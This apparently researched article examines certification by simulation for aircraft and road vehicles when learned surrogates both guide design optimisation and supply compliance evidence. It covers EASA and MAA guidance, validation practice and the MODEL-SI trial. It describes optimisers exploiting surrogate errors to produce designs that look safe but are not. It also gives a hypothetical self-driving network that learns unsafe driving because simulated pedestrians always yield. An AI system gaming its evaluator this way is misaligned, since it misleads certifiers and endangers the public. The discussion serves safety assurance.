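# Certification by simulation when the simulator and the design tool share AI components

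## How simulation became evidence, and where learned models entered

Certification by simulation uses computed results in place of some physical tests to show that a product meets its safety requirements. Makers of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices do this to some degree. The results have traditionally come from programs that solve the equations of physics. Machine-learning models can now do part of that work much faster, and other machine-learning models propose the designs. Problems can arise when the simulation and design tools share a component. For example, if an optimiser uses a learned model to find a shape, and the maker then uses the same model to predict the shape's strength for the certification authority, an error in the model can both cause a flaw in the design and hide it.

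### What certification decides

Certification determines whether a product may enter service in a given configuration and for a given use. For an aircraft, a public authority makes this decision, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the applicant is normally the manufacturer. The authority and the applicant first agree on a certification basis, the set of standards that the particular aircraft must meet. The applicant then shows compliance through analysis, simulation and testing. *Enabling Model-Based Aircraft Certification* (Cook, 2025) puts the cost of certifying the Airbus A350-900 at about 2.4 billion euros, a fifth of the programme's budget.

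The authority reviews part of the applicant's work rather than redoing it. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) describes a process that typically takes five years for a large aeroplane. The applicant may produce about 1,500 certification documents, and EASA may review 40 to 70 percent of them, depending on how novel and complex the matter is and how well the applicant's design organisation has performed. The FAA delegates some certification functions to manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes the concern this arrangement caused after the Boeing 737 Max crashes. Much therefore depends on the applicant's own checks, and if the applicant's engineers miss a flaw in a simulation tool, the authority may well miss it too.

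Road vehicles and medical devices come under other authorities and procedures. But in each sector the maker claims that the product will behave safely, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### Why makers offer simulation, and how the practice grew

Tests are slow and expensive. Keith Button reports in *Aerospace America* that the flight manoeuvres for a new aircraft usually take 12 to 18 months. On the ground, engineers put an aircraft in a rig and use cables to pull its wings upward until the wings snap. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on aircraft structures, notes that using tests alone to cover every critical condition could require an impractical number of test articles.

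Some tests are also dangerous. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 took off from Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine throttled back, to help establish how slowly the aircraft could safely climb away. A wing stalled, the wingtip struck the runway, and all four people aboard died. Button recounts that accident investigators concluded Gulfstream had not checked its target speeds with a simulation or a physics-based analysis, which could have shown that the pilot had no safe way to take off at the target speed. There are also conditions that nobody can stage, such as combinations of failures that no test pilot could fly.

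Simulation lets engineers examine many more conditions than tests do, so it can make a product safer as well as cheaper. EASA accepts this argument but warns that modern simulation software is often "deceivingly simple to use" and easily gives wrong results when its users lack experience or relevant test data.

Certification by analysis, as the aviation industry calls it, grew out of hand calculation backed by tests. Engineers computed stresses from standard references and tested enough structure to show that the calculations held. By the 1990s test costs were pushing the industry to seek more from analysis, and Symons and Morris (1997), in *Analytic certification of airframes*, reported on five years' work towards a procedure for certifying airframes this way. Large antenna installations have been certified by analysis since the early 2000s, according to Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues,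 in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics issued a recommended practice for replacing flight tests with modelling in 2021, and *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) gave similar guidance for helicopters. But Bekemeyer and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, write that aircraft certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing. Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, expect more widespread use in the 2040s if researchers close several gaps first. EASA finds the term "certification by analysis" somewhat inaccurate because it suggests that testing disappears.

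### A bracket, a solver and a surrogate

A metal bracket that carries a load on an engine has a base bolted to the engine casing, an arm that takes the load, and a corner where the two meet and stress concentrates. The maker has to show that the highest stress in the bracket, under a specified load, stays below what the metal can bear. The simulation's *context of use* is the question of whether the stress stays below that limit, together with the part the answer plays in the approval. *Credibility* means justified trust in the simulation's predictions for that context of use.

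A *solver* is a program that computes physical behaviour from equations. For the bracket it would be a finite-element code, which divides the metal into thousands of small elements, works out how each deforms under the load, and derives the stress from the deformation. Before anyone relies on the answer, engineers have separate jobs to do, which EASA's memorandum defines:

- *Verification* is checking that the program solves its equations correctly. An engineer can run the code on a problem with a known exact answer, then divide the bracket into finer elements and see whether the corner stress settles on one value.
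- *Validation* is checking how well the predictions match the real world for the intended use. Here the engineer loads a real bracket, measures the strain near the corner and compares.
- *Calibration* is adjusting the model's parameters, such as the stiffness of the bolts, so that it agrees better with measurements. Agreement with those same measurements is then weak evidence of validity, since the engineer arranged it.

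Each solver run on a power-electronics module took about 2.9 hours in Yeh's *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026). An engineer who wants to compare ten thousand shapes cannot wait that long for each one, and so trains a *surrogate*, a model that learns from solver results or measurements to predict the same quantities much faster. *Point-DeepONet* (2024) presents a surrogate for jet-engine brackets that predicts the stress throughout a part in a few seconds, more than 400 times faster than the solver. After about 50 evaluations, it has saved as much computation as it took to build.

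Comparing a surrogate with its solver shows only how well it reproduces the solver, so a surrogate can match closely and still be wrong about the world. In Yeh's work, the surrogate for warpage, the bending of the module as it cools, came within 0.5 percent of the solver on average for the designs Yeh checked. The uncalibrated solver missed the measured warpage of a real module by about 15 percent at the same stage of manufacture.

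Stress in a corner is also hard to reproduce. Jeon, Penwarden and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators*, trained surrogates on 5,052 solver cases and tested them on another 1,263, covering 2,105 bracket shapes in all. They were comparing training methods, not trying to reach the best possible accuracy. Averaged over test cases, the error was 10 to 20 percent of the solver's values for the three displacement components and 28 percent for stress. *GNN-Based Deep Surrogate Modeling of Knee Contact Mechanics* (2025) reports "peak shaving" in one of the two networks it studied. That network flattened the highest stresses, which are the ones that matter for injury.

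Close agreement on a part's overall behaviour is weak evidence that the predicted stress at a corner is right. *From Compact Orientation Distributions to Texture Evolution* (2026) describes simulations of an L-shaped bracket that used a learned network to model the material. Networks of three different depths gave peak forces within about 1 percent of one another, but the highest local stress was 4.8 percent greater with the shallowest network than with the deepest. That error happened to be on the safe side, but an engineer who looked only at the forces would not have detected it.

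### How one error shapes the design and then passes it

A *design tool* is software that proposes candidate designs. For the bracket, this is an optimiser that changes the shape step by step to minimise peak stress for a fixed amount of metal. The optimiser needs a score after each change, and whatever supplies that score is the *evaluator*. An evaluator can be a solver, a surrogate, a learned traffic simulator or a learned judge that grades results. Here it is the surrogate, because the solver is too slow.

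Suppose the surrogate learned mostly from brackets with thick corners and underestimates the stress in thin ones. The figures below, including the stress limit of 320 megapascals (MPa), are invented.

| Shape | Corner thickness | Peak stress from the surrogate | Peak stress from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting shape) | 6 mm | 290 MPa | 295 MPa |
| B | 4 mm | 265 MPa | 300 MPa |
| C | 2 mm | 240 MPa | 345 MPa |

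The optimiser moves from A to B to C because each step lowers the score. The surrogate predicts a 50 MPa fall in peak stress from A to C, but the solver calculates a 50 MPa rise, which puts C over the limit. If the maker then uses the surrogate again to show compliance, C passes with 80 MPa to spare and appears to be the safest of the three designs.

If *s*(*x*) is the solver's stress in shape *x*, and *e*(*x*) is the amount by which the surrogate underestimates it, then the optimiser minimises *s*(*x*) − *e*(*x*). It can do this by finding a shape with less stress or one with more error, and the score does not distinguish between them. When a surrogate has errors in both directions, the shapes it scores best will therefore tend to be ones whose stress it underestimates. The harder the optimiser searches, the more chances it has to find such shapes.

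Engineers have met this in practice. When Yeh ran the solver on designs that optimisers had chosen, it confirmed the warpage predictions but showed that the surrogate had underestimated stress in the ceramic layer by as much as 26 percent. None of the solver-confirmed designs improved on the ceramic stress already present in the original data. Yeh treats these stress results as indicative only, because they depend on how finely the solver divides the ceramic. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for chips, calls the same pattern the "optimization illusion", in which a surrogate that did well on data held back from training predicts that a design meets its target, but the solver shows that it misses by a wide margin. *ShapeBench* (2026) reports a car body with a strong score for low drag, but also signs that the optimiser had exploited the surrogate and that the shape had little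 physical credibility.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem because they use ordinary designs. In the bracket data of Jeon and colleagues, 98 percent of the shapes in the test set also appear in the training set under a different load. An optimiser is meant to produce unseen shapes, and Jeon and colleagues state that their benchmark does not measure performance on them.

In this story the design tool and the evidence rely on the same surrogate, but subtler overlaps can have a similar effect. A *shared component* is anything that the design tool and the evaluator have in common: a model's weights, a larger model from which both are derived, training data, the solver that produced the data, or a software agent that set both up. If the maker trains a second surrogate for the compliance report on the same thick-cornered brackets, it may well underestimate thin corners too. If the solver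 itself used elements too coarse to resolve the corner, every surrogate trained on its output would reproduce the error, and so would rerunning the solver at the same coarseness. Only a finer computation or a physical test of a real bracket would reveal it.

### Learned products, learned design tools and learned evidence tools

Discussions of AI in certification often conflate three uses of a learned model. The first is a model inside the product, such as a network that reads a medical scan or steers a car. It runs in service, and its mistakes affect users. The second is a model that helps design the product but does not ship with it. The third is a model that produces evidence for the authority, such as a surrogate that computes the stress figures in a compliance report.

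The bracket itself contains no AI, so rules that cover only AI inside products would not apply to it. A poor design tool is not dangerous on its own, because sound evidence will expose a weak bracket however it was designed. A surrogate that misses weaknesses in thin corners may also do little harm when the designs come from engineers who rarely draw thin corners. The combination is worse than either part, because an optimiser that relies on the surrogate's scores steers designs towards the shapes for which the evidence is weakest. The subject here is the overlap between learned design tools and learned evidence tools.

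Aircraft makers have long used the same solvers first in design and later, with the experience gained, in certification, Willem Doeland of EASA told Button. A solver can mislead an optimiser, as a surrogate can, but the computation it needs limits how many candidates the optimiser can try. An engineer can also inspect the equations and element sizes that determine the solver's weak points. A surrogate's weak points depend on which cases its training data covered, and it is fast enough for the optimiser to search far more candidates.

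Research on brackets shows how close the two uses have come. *SimJEB* (2021), a public collection for testing surrogates, contains brackets that structural engineers designed by hand. Hong, Shin and colleagues considered such collections too small, so for *DeepJEB* (2024) they used deep generative models to produce new brackets and an automated pipeline to compute the stresses. Jeon and colleagues trained their surrogates on shapes derived from that set. If a company used the same generator to propose its next bracket, the design tool would have influenced the evaluator's training data. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) goes further, with an AI agent that ranks candidate designs by a surrogate's predictions and can switch to full simulation when accuracy is critical.

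Learned models are less established as formal evidence, at least in aviation. Garcia's 2026 overview of vibration and flutter lists AI surrogates under future developments. EASA has backed a project, MODEL-SI, on what a digital twin (a detailed computer replica) could contribute to certifying electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, given current AI methods.

A self-driving car can combine all three uses. The driving network is part of the product, and it also proposes the behaviour that the maker wants approved. If engineers train it in a learned traffic simulator and then offer results from that simulator as evidence of safety, a problem like the thin corner can arise in driving. For example, if the simulated pedestrians always step back from an approaching car, the network can learn to keep driving and still have an excellent safety record in the simulator.

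## Getting simulation accepted for an aircraft

An aircraft maker that wants a computed stress to count as evidence must first persuade the authority that computation is a suitable way to show compliance. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), the proposed certification memorandum CM-S-014, sets out what the agency expects for the structure of large aeroplanes. The text is still a proposal. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, revised on 17 December 2025, lists it as in "CRD review", the stage at which the agency works through consultation comments, and in 2026 Garcia still linked to the 2020 version. Even a final memorandum would be non-binding guidance, but the proposal is a good indication of what EASA's structures experts will ask.

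The memorandum covers finite-element codes like the bracket's solver, and the related finite-difference and finite-volume methods. EASA adds that many of the same considerations apply to other kinds of analysis. It lists reduced-order modelling among the modelling choices that applicants should document and justify. This technique, which compresses a large model into a small one, is older than the learned surrogate and related to it.

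### Agreeing the means of compliance

In its certification plans, the applicant proposes a means of compliance for each requirement, and the authority decides whether to accept it (EASA, *Additional information and links*, 2026). For structures, applicants can use testing alone or analysis supported by tests, and in most cases they choose the latter.

EASA does not want to disturb mixes of testing and simulation that it has accepted for years. It applies more scrutiny when an applicant wants to rely on simulation more than before, skip tests that it would once have run, extrapolate beyond what EASA has accepted, or use a technique that is new to the company. A manufacturer that uses a learned surrogate in a compliance report for the first time would probably meet several of these conditions.

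EASA asks for early agreement on a validation strategy that covers the available and planned tests, the measures for comparing the model with test results, and how the applicant will calibrate the model. Early agreement helps because disputes over whether a model is still valid for a new design can take a long time, and tests take time and money to prepare.

### Grading how critical the model is

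EASA judges criticality case by case. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has a more explicit method, in *Digital Models and Simulations Supporting Airworthiness-Related Decision-Making*, its Regulatory Article 5812. The MAA grades a model on two scales. *Influence* is the degree to which the model's results affect the decision, given how much other information there is and how good it is. *Consequence* is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. An annex combines them in an example matrix, adapted from a NASA standard for models and simulations:

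| Consequence of a wrong decision | Negligible influence | Minor influence | Moderate influence | Significant influence | Controlling influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (reportable injuries) | D | D | C | C | B |
| Major (more serious or many injuries) | D | C | C | B | B |
| Critical (one or two deaths) | C | C | B | B | A |
| Catastrophic (three or more deaths, or one member of the public) | C | B | B | A | A |

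At Level D the applicant may choose which requirements of the modelling standard to apply. At Level C the applicant may tailor them, but the results count as certification evidence only if the MAA agrees to the tailoring. At Levels B and A the applicant must apply all the requirements. Level A also requires a safety argument that the applicant has mitigated the risks of the more serious consequences.

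Suppose the engine bracket described earlier is on a transport aircraft, and its failure could bring the aircraft down with everyone on board. The consequence is catastrophic. If the maker loads a finished bracket in a test rig and uses simulation only as a supporting check, the model's influence might be minor, which gives Level B. If the maker drops the test and relies on the computed stress, the influence becomes controlling and the level rises to A. A controlling model never falls below Level B, even when the worst outcome is a reportable injury.

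The MAA also considers models built for decisions in which they have little influence and later proposed for decisions in which they have a lot. It calls this change "typically very challenging" and does not recommend it, though a good record of past assurance may help. A surrogate first used inside an optimiser and later in the compliance report is an example. A maker that foresees the second use would do better to meet the higher level from the start.

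As one example of an extra measure for Level A, the MAA suggests that applicants who use a surrogate or reduced-order model to save computation should show that they can reconstruct the original model from it with reasonable accuracy. The wording refers to "decompositions", which suits methods that break solver results into a few basic patterns, because an engineer can add the patterns back together and see what the compression lost. A neural network produces no such patterns, so the nearest equivalent may be to compare its predictions with the solver's across the whole range of use. A surrogate that accurately reproduced a faulty solver would pass either check.

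The matrix comes from Issue 2 of the article. The current text is Issue 3, of May 2025, according to the government's page for *Regulatory Article (RA) 5812* (2021). The MAA's amendment notice lists a new footnote and no renumbered paragraphs, so Issue 3 probably still contains the matrix.

### Verifying the program and each calculation

EASA divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks that the program implements its equations and algorithms correctly, and engineers need to repeat it only if the code changes. Calculation verification checks that a particular analysis is accurate, so engineers must do it for each one.

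The most rigorous code checks measure how the error shrinks as the elements get smaller. For many methods the error is roughly *C·h^p*, where *h* is the element size, *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of accuracy that theory predicts. If *p* is 2, halving the element size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the observed order is 1 and the code may contain a mistake. The check requires a problem with a known answer. If there isn't one, engineers can choose a formula as the answer, work out which loads would produce it, and see whether the code reproduces it.

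EASA checks the compliance data that software tools generate, but it does not approve the tools themselves. How much it checks depends on its level of involvement in the project. It has no certification specifications for qualifying simulation software. It expects the developer of a commercial package to have verified the code and to supply the evidence on request. Applicants must do this work themselves for any software they write, including scripts around a commercial package.

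A maker cannot get a general EASA approval for a surrogate and then reuse it on every project, because the agency looks at the results and their justification each time. A maker that trains its own surrogate is presumably in the same position as one that writes its own software, but much of classical code verification does not apply to a network trained on examples. An engineer can check that the program runs the network correctly, but the network has no element size to refine and no theoretical order of accuracy to compare with. The maker therefore has to rely more on validation.

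EASA also asks users to check that each new release of a program still reproduces earlier results. A retrained surrogate needs the same check, since new weights can change its predictions for any input.

### Predicting test results before seeing them

Engineers usually validate aircraft structures through a pyramid of tests. They start at the bottom with coupons, small samples of material that are pulled until they break. They then test structural elements, details, subcomponents, components and sometimes the whole aircraft. Each level has fewer and more complex specimens than the one below, and engineers compare predictions with measurements at every level. If the computed strain in a finished bracket is wrong, earlier comparisons help engineers tell whether the error comes from the material data, the model of the corner or the model of the bolted joint. Measurements also vary between specimens,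 so EASA typically wants several tests at different levels to avoid validating a model against an outlier.

The analysts should produce their predictions before they see the test results. EASA gives the reason plainly: otherwise they may tweak the simulation until it agrees. The memorandum also gives figures for how close the agreement should be:

| Quantity | Agreement generally considered acceptable |
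|---|---|
| Deformation | Within 5 percent of the test |
| Stress and strain | Within 10 percent |
| Natural frequencies of vibration | Within 10 percent |
| Shape of a vibration, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match | 0.9 or 0.95 |
| Head Injury Criterion, a score computed from the acceleration of a crash dummy's head | Peak value within 100 units |

EASA stresses that these are not "hard" criteria. A larger discrepancy may be tolerable in a condition that is far from critical, but the applicant has to justify it. For comparison, the warpage predicted by Yeh's uncalibrated solver differed from the measured value by about three times the usual allowance for deformation.

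In a crash test the timing of a load matters as well as its peak. For such cases EASA describes the Sprague and Geers method, which compares a computed history *c*(*t*) with a measured one *m*(*t*):

- magnitude error: *M* = √(∫*c*² d*t* / ∫*m*² d*t*) − 1
- phase error: *P* = (1/π) arccos[∫*cm* d*t* / √(∫*c*² d*t* · ∫*m*² d*t*)]
- combined error: *C* = √(*M*² + *P*²)

A simulation that predicts the right force a moment too late has a small *M* and a large *P*. If it predicts the right timing but 20 percent too much force throughout, *M* is 0.2 and *P* is zero.

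When the model agrees poorly with test results, the applicant may calibrate it. EASA prefers that the applicant collect more data to understand the physics better or reduce the uncertainty in an input. It warns against adjusting parameters "randomly" to match the test, because the parameters can end up with unrealistic values and the model may then be valid only for the tests used to tune it. Applicants should define and justify their calibration method as part of certification.

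Training a network on measurements comes close to what EASA warns against, because the training algorithm adjusts thousands of weights to improve the match, and none of them has a physical value that an engineer could recognise as unrealistic. The best protection is to test the network on measurements that were not used in training. EASA's rule on blind prediction concerns what analysts know, but for a surrogate it should also cover the training data. However honest the analysts are, agreement with last year's bracket tests is not a prediction if those tests were in the training set.

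The same applies to the choice of tests. Engineers often use simulation to decide which locations and load cases are critical, and then test only those. EASA asks them to check that choice against the test results. If a surrogate underestimates stress in thin corners, engineers may put their strain gauges on the arm of the bracket instead, where prediction and measurement agree very well. Placing a few gauges where the surrogate predicts the part to be safe could reveal the error.

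### Allowing for uncertainty

Some uncertainty, called aleatory, comes from natural variation, such as small differences in stiffness between batches of metal. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with the approximate turbulence models in fluid-dynamics codes, and more experiments can reduce it. At a minimum, EASA asks applicants to put error bands on their test results. When the bands of test and analysis overlap completely, engineers normally consider the agreement satisfactory, though EASA notes that both could still be wrong.

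In principle, an applicant can describe each uncertain input by a probability distribution, run the model many times and get a distribution of stresses. EASA found in 2020 that this approach remained mostly in research. Industry mainly relies on safety factors, cautious assumptions and varying the most important parameters to see how much the result changes. Designs produced this way may not be fully optimised. Applicants who want to remove some of this caution, or cut the supporting tests, should pay more attention to uncertainty.

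Optimisers remove material that the requirements do not strictly need. In a traditional design, the strength of that spare material also covers errors that nobody has identified. A maker who lets an optimiser remove it therefore needs a better estimate of the surrogate model's error than a maker who keeps a heavier bracket.

### Justifying extrapolation

A model that has passed its tests is credible only within a certain range, which EASA calls the validation domain. For a newly developed aircraft, the maker typically tests load cases that envelop the critical ones as far as practical. The validated model then replaces tests for the remaining, less critical cases, and no extrapolation is needed.

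A new use often lies partly outside the domain. If a maker raises the permitted weight of an approved aircraft, analysis alone may be enough to justify the higher loads, perhaps with a few tests of particular features. If someone wants to apply a model of bird strikes on metal to a composite structure, EASA would expect new tests and probably changes to the model itself. Between these extremes, the decision depends on how similar the new design is to the old one, which EASA admits is a matter of engineering judgement and can lead to significant discussions. A series of small changes can add up to a large one, so applicants should examine the cumulative effect.

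An optimiser can, in an afternoon, take a corner from 6 mm to 2 mm through a series of small steps. Each step may look minor, but the final shape lies well outside the range that the tests covered.

EASA also mentions a numerical trigger, where the applicant might agree to run more tests whenever the computed strain exceeds, say, 80 percent of the maximum allowable value. The invented bracket figures from earlier show how this can fail when the design tool and the evaluator share a surrogate. In elastic metal, stress rises in proportion to strain, so with a limit of 320 MPa the trigger is 256 MPa. The surrogate predicts 290 MPa for shape A and 265 MPa for shape B, so both would be tested. It predicts 240 MPa for shape C, so C would not be tested, even though it is the only one of the three that exceeds the limit according to the solver. A trigger based on how far a shape lies from those already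 tested would have sent C to test.

### Keeping records

The applicant must record the models, inputs, software versions, hardware and limitations in enough detail for EASA to follow the work. EU rules require the applicant to keep this information available, and EASA generally expects it to do so until the design leaves service. An applicant that cannot store everything may keep only the final model and its inputs, as long as it can reproduce the results. Rebuilding a lost model is a poor alternative because the new results may not match the old ones.

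The maker needs to keep a surrogate's weights to reproduce a result, and to explain the result it also needs to keep the training data, the version of the solver that produced the data, and the training settings. These records also help when the maker has to establish which components the design tool and the evaluator share.

### What the seat and rotorcraft guidance lets simulation replace

Certifying aircraft seats is one of the more settled uses of simulation. The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-146A (2018), *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis*, applies to seats in both aeroplanes and rotorcraft, which must protect occupants in a crash. EASA takes its 100-unit figure for head injury from this circular and cites it for guidance on which seat changes an applicant could justify by validated analysis and which would need a test. Simulation can therefore replace some repeat crash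 tests when a maker modifies a seat, but physical tests still support the model.

Under the circular, the applicant accounts for uncertainty by applying a reduction factor, based on the variability of the test data, to the regulatory limits for head injury and spinal load. Only tests with results below the reduced limits may be used to validate the model, and the computed results must also stay below those limits. The applicant presents the evidence in a Validation and Analysis Report, which EASA offers as one example of good documentation.

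The *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* cover the flight requirements for small and large rotorcraft and related matters such as flying on instruments. The simulation models the aircraft's behaviour in flight and could replace or reduce flight tests. Applicants start with the paragraph of the regulations that they must satisfy and work out from it what the simulation must be able to do, using judgements on influence, predictability and credibility. Influence has much the same role as in the British matrix, and predictability concerns how far the simulation must go beyond the available test data.

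Newer guidance goes further for aircraft that take off vertically. EUROCAE's ED-342, *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026), describes how piloted simulation can partly or fully replace flight tests of handling. Fewer documents cover structural parts such as the bracket. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025), for instance, excludes structural design and modelling.

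### MODEL-SI, a trial with a learned surrogate

EASA has commissioned one substantial trial of a learned surrogate for certification. In the MODEL-SI project, Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) built a digital twin of a small electric vertical-takeoff aircraft and presented its results in EASA's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024). The conclusions are ZHAW's and do not bind EASA.

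The team kept conventional programs for the aircraft's motion and structural bending, and used a neural network for the rotor forces. The network took the airspeed, two airflow angles and the speeds of five rotors, and returned each rotor's thrust and torque. The team first trained it on about 2,000 results from a simple rotor model, then froze some of its layers and trained the rest on about 60 results from a more accurate solver, which follows the vortices in the rotors' wakes. The network was Bayesian, meaning its weights are probability distributions, so repeated runs give slightly different answers. The spread of those answers serves as an estimate of uncertainty.

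The team cross-validated by holding back each fifth of the data in turn, and the average error was 3.06 percent. A network trained only on the more accurate data had an error of 10.8 percent. Co-kriging, an established statistical method for combining less accurate and more accurate data, had an error of 3.9 percent and trained in about 4 minutes instead of 55.

These figures measure agreement with simulated data. The team had planned to use detailed fluid dynamics as its reference, but simulations with turning rotors required too much computation to build a training set within 20 months, so it ran only a few. For the complete aircraft, three fluid-dynamics runs gave a front-propeller thrust of between 24.9 and 27.6 newtons. The vortex solver, which produced the network's best training data, gave 22.7 newtons, which is 9 to 18 percent lower. This gap is several times larger than the network's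 own average error, and testing the network against the vortex solver could not have revealed it.

The two kinds of solver have different sources of error, and the ZHAW team concluded that a safer approach could have used each to detect the other's errors. The team also flew the aircraft with accelerometers and strain gauges on board and compared the recordings with the simulation.

The network's uncertainty estimate sometimes stayed level on difficult cases where its error grew, so the estimate may not have shown when the network was least reliable. The error on test data was not always a reliable guide either, and people had to inspect the results by hand. The simulation also ran much slower with the network than with the simple rotor model, and in some conditions it could not run in real time.

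ZHAW considered letting AI choose where to run the digital twin and recommend flight tests according to the twin's uncertainty. The team thought this was feasible with networks of this kind, subject to careful validation. But if the uncertainty estimate stays low where the error is high, the AI would recommend flight tests in the wrong conditions. The team's answer was "probably not or not yet" on whether AI should drive the whole certification process.

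ZHAW judged neural networks a mature and reliable way to do regression, which means predicting numbers from examples. It expected more difficulty with learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that the data and the training process were sound, which it found difficult and expensive to provide. In *Regulation Guidance with AI*, Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues (2024) examined the accepted ways of showing that a vertical-takeoff aircraft is free of flutter and similar instabilities. They summed up the result as "Everything is gap!" because an applicant need not disclose anything about its use of a learned model.

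To fill the gap, they propose documenting the model's training and running a programme of tests, including some for failures and adverse conditions that are rare in ordinary data. They also want the model validated on high-fidelity cases that were not in its training data, which requires more of the most expensive data. They concede that EASA's AI guidance and the general AI standards help make a process trustworthy, but not the product.

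### Whether AI guidance reaches tools that only produce evidence

EASA's work on AI has focused on systems used in aviation operations, such as assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers. Its main technical guidance is the AI Concept Paper, whose Issue 2 dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August 2026. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual aviation domains.

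It is not clear where a stress surrogate used in a design office belongs in this programme. Garcia refers engineers interested in surrogates to the Concept Paper and the 2025 proposal, and ZHAW assumed that learning assurance would apply to its network. But Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows "AI and tools" as a strand of work separate from the rulemaking.

EASA (2026) gives the clearest statement on such tools, in a paper prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The paper covers AI-based tools used by approved organisations, which include most aircraft manufacturers. EASA says a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If nobody does and safety-related work depends on those outputs, EASA wants the tool qualified, with more rigour where the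 risk is greater. On that reasoning, a surrogate whose stress figures go into a compliance report without such verification would need qualification.

As of late 2026, EASA has said how it thinks evidence tools should be treated, but the paper only describes an approach, and the 2025 specifications are still a proposal. The general duty to show that an analysis is credible applies whether or not the analysis uses AI. The British military article is more direct, since it covers any model used to support an airworthiness decision and explicitly mentions surrogates.

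The FAA's position is less clear. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe American and European policies on machine learning as complementary but "presently different", but they are discussing learned functions on board aircraft. An applicant would be unwise to assume either that FAA policy on AI covers a surrogate used only for evidence or that it exempts one. The applicant should raise the question with the FAA when it proposes its means of compliance, before it builds its case on the surrogate's results.

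## Getting simulation accepted for a road vehicle

Road-vehicle rules allow simulation evidence in two ways. A manufacturer can use a virtual test to meet a conventional requirement, such as the load that a structural part must withstand. This route depends mostly on whether the model reproduces a particular test. Simulation can also form part of a broader argument that an automated driving system is safe. That argument has to cover far more traffic situations than anyone could stage, and learned simulators matter most here.

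Both routes usually lead to type approval. A public authority approves a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer may then sell others of the same type. The authority designates an organisation, called a technical service, to carry out tests and assessments on its behalf.

### Virtual tests of conventional requirements

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the framework law for approving motor vehicles and trailers, sets out how to validate a mathematical model for virtual testing. The model's results must be compared with those of a physical test and proven comparable. The manufacturer or the technical service then submits a validation report to the approval authority. The manufacturer must also document the data and auxiliary tools used in the calculation and make them available to the technical service.

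The authority must be told of any later change to the model or software that is likely to invalidate the validation report, and it may require a new validation. Retraining a surrogate would normally count as such a change. But an optimiser changes the design, not the model, so a surrogate validated on a thick-cornered bracket could later assess a thin-cornered one without triggering this requirement. The validation report should therefore state the range of designs that the physical comparison supports.

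SVS FEM's *Simulation Credibility* (2026), a presentation at an Ansys simulation conference, sketches a possible procedure for crash simulation. It combines an audit by the assessor with a reference validation, in which the assessor witnesses some of the work:

1. The manufacturer sets up a management system for simulation.
2. It documents the toolchain, the connected set of programs that produces the results, in a handbook.
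3. It calibrates the model.
4. It simulates the load case that approval requires.
5. A laboratory runs the physical test.
6. The two sides compare the results, and the simulation can be run again if necessary.
7. The validated model goes on to further simulation.

When the simulation is run before the physical test, its first result is a blind prediction, as EASA prefers for aircraft. If the model is adjusted after the test, it needs another physical test because the rerun is no longer blind.

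### The UN rules on automated driving

An automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations established a Global Technical Regulation for such systems, GTR No. 26. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects the forum's papers and meeting reports.

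The same session approved a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, a period that ends at the end of January 2027.

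The GTR takes effect through national law, so details may differ between countries. China's representative said the country's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods (summary on GlobalAutoRegs).

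According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria than on the manufacturer's own safety work. Five main parts of the rules matter here.

The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, meaning an organisation and processes to find and control risks throughout the product's life. Assessors audit this system.

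It must also submit a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. One claim might be that the car avoids children who step out from behind parked vehicles. The argument would explain why a set of situations covers that danger, and the evidence might be ten thousand simulated runs and thirty on a track. As a general benchmark, the system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

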